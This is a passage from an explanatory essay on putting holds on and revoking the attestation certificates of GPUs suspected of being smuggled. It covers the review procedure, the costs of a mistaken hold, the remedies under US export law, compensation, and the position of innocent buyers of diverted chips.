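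3. **Place a hold.** The maker publishes suspected diversion as the reason, so that relying parties don't mistake it for a stolen key. The hold ends after 30 days unless a reviewer confirms it.
4. **Set a deadline for evidence.** The operator has 10 days to send records or offer an inspection, and can ask for more time. The maker has to answer within three working days.
5. **Get an independent review.** The reviewer must have had no part in the hold and no responsibility for sales. For chips sold to many countries, this could be the outside panel with joint signatures.
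6. **Reinstate or revoke.** If the maker was wrong, it lifts the hold immediately and publishes a correction. If it was right, it gives written reasons and revokes the certificates permanently.

Suppose the Malaysian firm in the running example is honest and only moved its eight servers to another building. The maker gives notice on day 68 and places the hold on day 70. The firm sends its moving company's invoice on day 73, and an inspector visits on day 75.

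The inspector can run a stronger check than reading the labels. She disconnects the servers from outside networks so that they can't pass her request to GPUs elsewhere. Then she chooses a random number and asks all 64 GPUs for signed reports that include it. If the reports match the missing certificates, the GPUs are in the building. The maker lifts the hold on day 77.

### Why a hold is easier to undo

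To lift a hold, the maker publishes a new list without the certificate, and its status server returns "good" again. The operator doesn't have to change anything on the chip.

Under the internet standard, other revocations are permanent. The maker would have to sign a new certificate with a new serial number and get it to verifiers, although it could reuse the chip's existing key. Today the chip supplies two of the five certificates in its chain. If the revoked certificate is stored on the chip, the maker would need a tool to replace it or a driver that could supply the new one instead. NVIDIA currently advises getting a replacement for a revoked device, which would waste a $39,000 GPU that has nothing wrong with it.

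A hold can keep having an effect for days after it is lifted. In the running example, the maker publishes a list every day and relying parties may keep a copy for seven days. A customer who saved the old list just before the corrected one came out could keep refusing the GPUs for up to eight days, until day 85. A seven-day hold could therefore cost the firm 15 days of rent, or about $63,000 for 64 GPUs at $2.74 per GPU per hour.

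Saved copies can delay the start of the refusal as well as the end, so some customers would refuse the GPUs for less time. The firm can shorten the delay at the end by getting a freshly signed "good" answer from the maker and passing it to its customers, much as a website staples a status answer to its certificate. Relying parties could also agree to look up any held chip again before refusing it, which would take one small query.

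A court order might be a less reliable way to recover. In the discussion of the Alegeus case, Suchan Seo suggested that a court could make a CA reverse a revocation. Palmer replied that a restraining order normally stops someone from acting and doesn't force them to act. Seo responded that existing status answers last only about a week, so a court could forbid the CA to sign new ones that repeated the revocation. That would not be enough for a GPU operator, because a careful verifier refuses a chip without a current status. The operator would need an order that made the maker sign a new "good" status.

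### The remedies that exist now

US export law has several ways to challenge a government decision, but its drafters didn't design any of them for revoked chips.

| Remedy | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a temporary denial order | A judge recommends and the head of BIS decides | The order stays in force during the appeal |
| Appeal against certain other BIS actions | The head of BIS or a delegate | The appeal must arrive within 45 days |
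| Removal from the Entity List | A committee of government departments | The committee must be unanimous |
| Permission to deal in an item after a violation | BIS | Dealing in it without permission can be illegal |

A temporary denial order, which BIS can obtain without a hearing, is the closest thing to a hold. *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), lets the target appeal at any time. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving government agencies, has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the head of BIS then has five working days to decide. If chipmakers matched those limits, a lawful operator would have an answer in about three weeks.

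Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman, appealed in February 2026 against an order that had expired three years earlier, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. Because of a gap in government funding, the judge didn't receive the case until May. According to *In the Matter of* (Federal Register, 2026), the judge recommended dismissal because there was no longer an order to cancel. He said that even if BIS had been wrong and the order had still been in force, he could not have awarded costs, removed the case from public records or ordered a public correction. There is no sign in the decision that De Geetere was innocent, and BIS had also put him on the Entity List, but an innocent person would have faced the same limits.

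Other appeals have failed too. The head of BIS dismissed the travel company Pegas Touristik's appeal over an order against Nordwind Airlines, according to the Federal Register (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Denies Temporary Denial Order Appeal Involving Alleged Russia Export Violations* (2024) reports that Alexey Sumchenko lost because the judge agreed that an export violation was imminent. Temporary orders can also last for years. In September 2025, BIS asked to renew one issued against Ural Airlines in October 2022, and nobody opposed the request.

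Under eCFR's *§ 766.23 Related persons*, BIS can extend these orders to companies linked to the target by ownership, control or business connections. A lawful data centre could therefore lose access to US technology because of something its parent company did. It can appeal, but it can't oppose the issue or renewal of the original order.

It is easier to get onto the Entity List than off it because, according to BIS, the committee adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. The listed party must write to the committee in English to explain why it should be removed, and BIS replies in writing. Some requests succeed, as when BIS removed one party after the committee approved its request. Requests are probably rare, since the government expects only about 20, each taking about 15 hours' work, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests*.

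If the committee refuses, the party can't use the general appeals process in BIS's *Part 756*. Courts offer limited help too, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies. The party can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. BIS may also show classified evidence to the judge in private, so the party might never see it.

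These remedies apply to government decisions. If NVIDIA revoked a chip on its own initiative, the operator would have to negotiate or sue under its contract. A second-hand buyer with no contract would be in an even weaker position. This is a good reason for makers to offer their own appeals process to anyone who can show that they hold the chip.

### Who should pay for a mistake?

The maker is the obvious party to compensate the operator when the mistake is in the maker's own records, because it can prevent such errors at the lowest cost. A contract could promise a fixed sum for each GPU-day of a mistaken hold, based on a published rental index. Without such a promise, the maker's terms may exclude claims for lost income, as business contracts often do. But a maker facing large claims might avoid revoking any chips, even those it had good reason to think were smuggled.

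If the maker acted on a finding by BIS, it seems fairer for the government to pay. But there is no compensation scheme for this, and De Geetere's judge could not even have awarded costs. An operator might claim that the government had taken its property, but it would probably struggle to win if it still had the chips and could run them. Congress would need to legislate to give lawful operators a right to compensation.

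An insurance fund could pay without waiting for the maker and the government to settle who was at fault. In the earlier example, 4,900 lawful chips out of a million were flagged. If each lost 14 days of rent at $2.74 an hour, the total would be about $4.5 million, or $4.50 for every chip sold. If every mistaken hold idled a whole server, the cost would rise to $36 a chip, which is still less than 0.1% of a $39,000 GPU.

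This cost is small enough to include in the sale price. The fund would have to wait until the chips were reinstated before paying, so that smugglers couldn't collect. The maker should also pay part of each claim, to give it more reason to check its records before revoking chips. The estimate leaves out lost customers and damaged reputations, which might cost an operator more than two weeks' rent.

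### The innocent buyer of a smuggled chip

Suppose a German university buys the eight servers at a normal price on day 30. It asks an established reseller for proof of origin and runs an attestation, which shows that every certificate is good. On day 70 the maker puts the certificates on hold, and the investigation confirms that someone had smuggled the servers before the sale.

The maker made no error, so the university can't ask it to correct one. The university also now knows about the diversion from the notice, so it may need BIS's permission to keep using the GPUs. It may have to stop its research while it waits. BIS could avoid this by giving a temporary general permission to buyers who report promptly.

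The argument for keeping the revocation is that an exception for innocent buyers would help smugglers. They could sell through respectable resellers, and each buyer would then ask to have the certificates restored. A dishonest buyer could also pretend not to have known that the chips were diverted. The law of stolen goods is often strict for similar reasons. For example, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen car usually has to give it up and try to recover the money from the seller.

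Unlike a stolen car, the university's GPUs have no earlier owner who wants them back, since the maker and the distributor have already been paid. The export rules exist to keep the chips from certain countries and users, and a German university is normally not among them. Permanently revoking the chips' certificates would punish the university without taking anything from the smuggler, who already has the money.

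The better rule would depend on where the chips are now and what the buyer did. If the maker could lawfully have sold the chips to this buyer, and the buyer checked them before paying and names the seller, BIS should permit their use and the maker should lift the hold. Naming the seller would give investigators a lead. A buyer who paid half the market price in cash, or who returned to the same seller after a first warning, would have a much weaker claim.

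A university in Shanghai that made the same checks would be just as innocent, but restoring its certificates would defeat the purpose of the export controls. It should be able to recover its money from the reseller. If the reseller has disappeared, the university will bear the loss unless an insurance fund covers buyers whose chips the maker was right to revoke.
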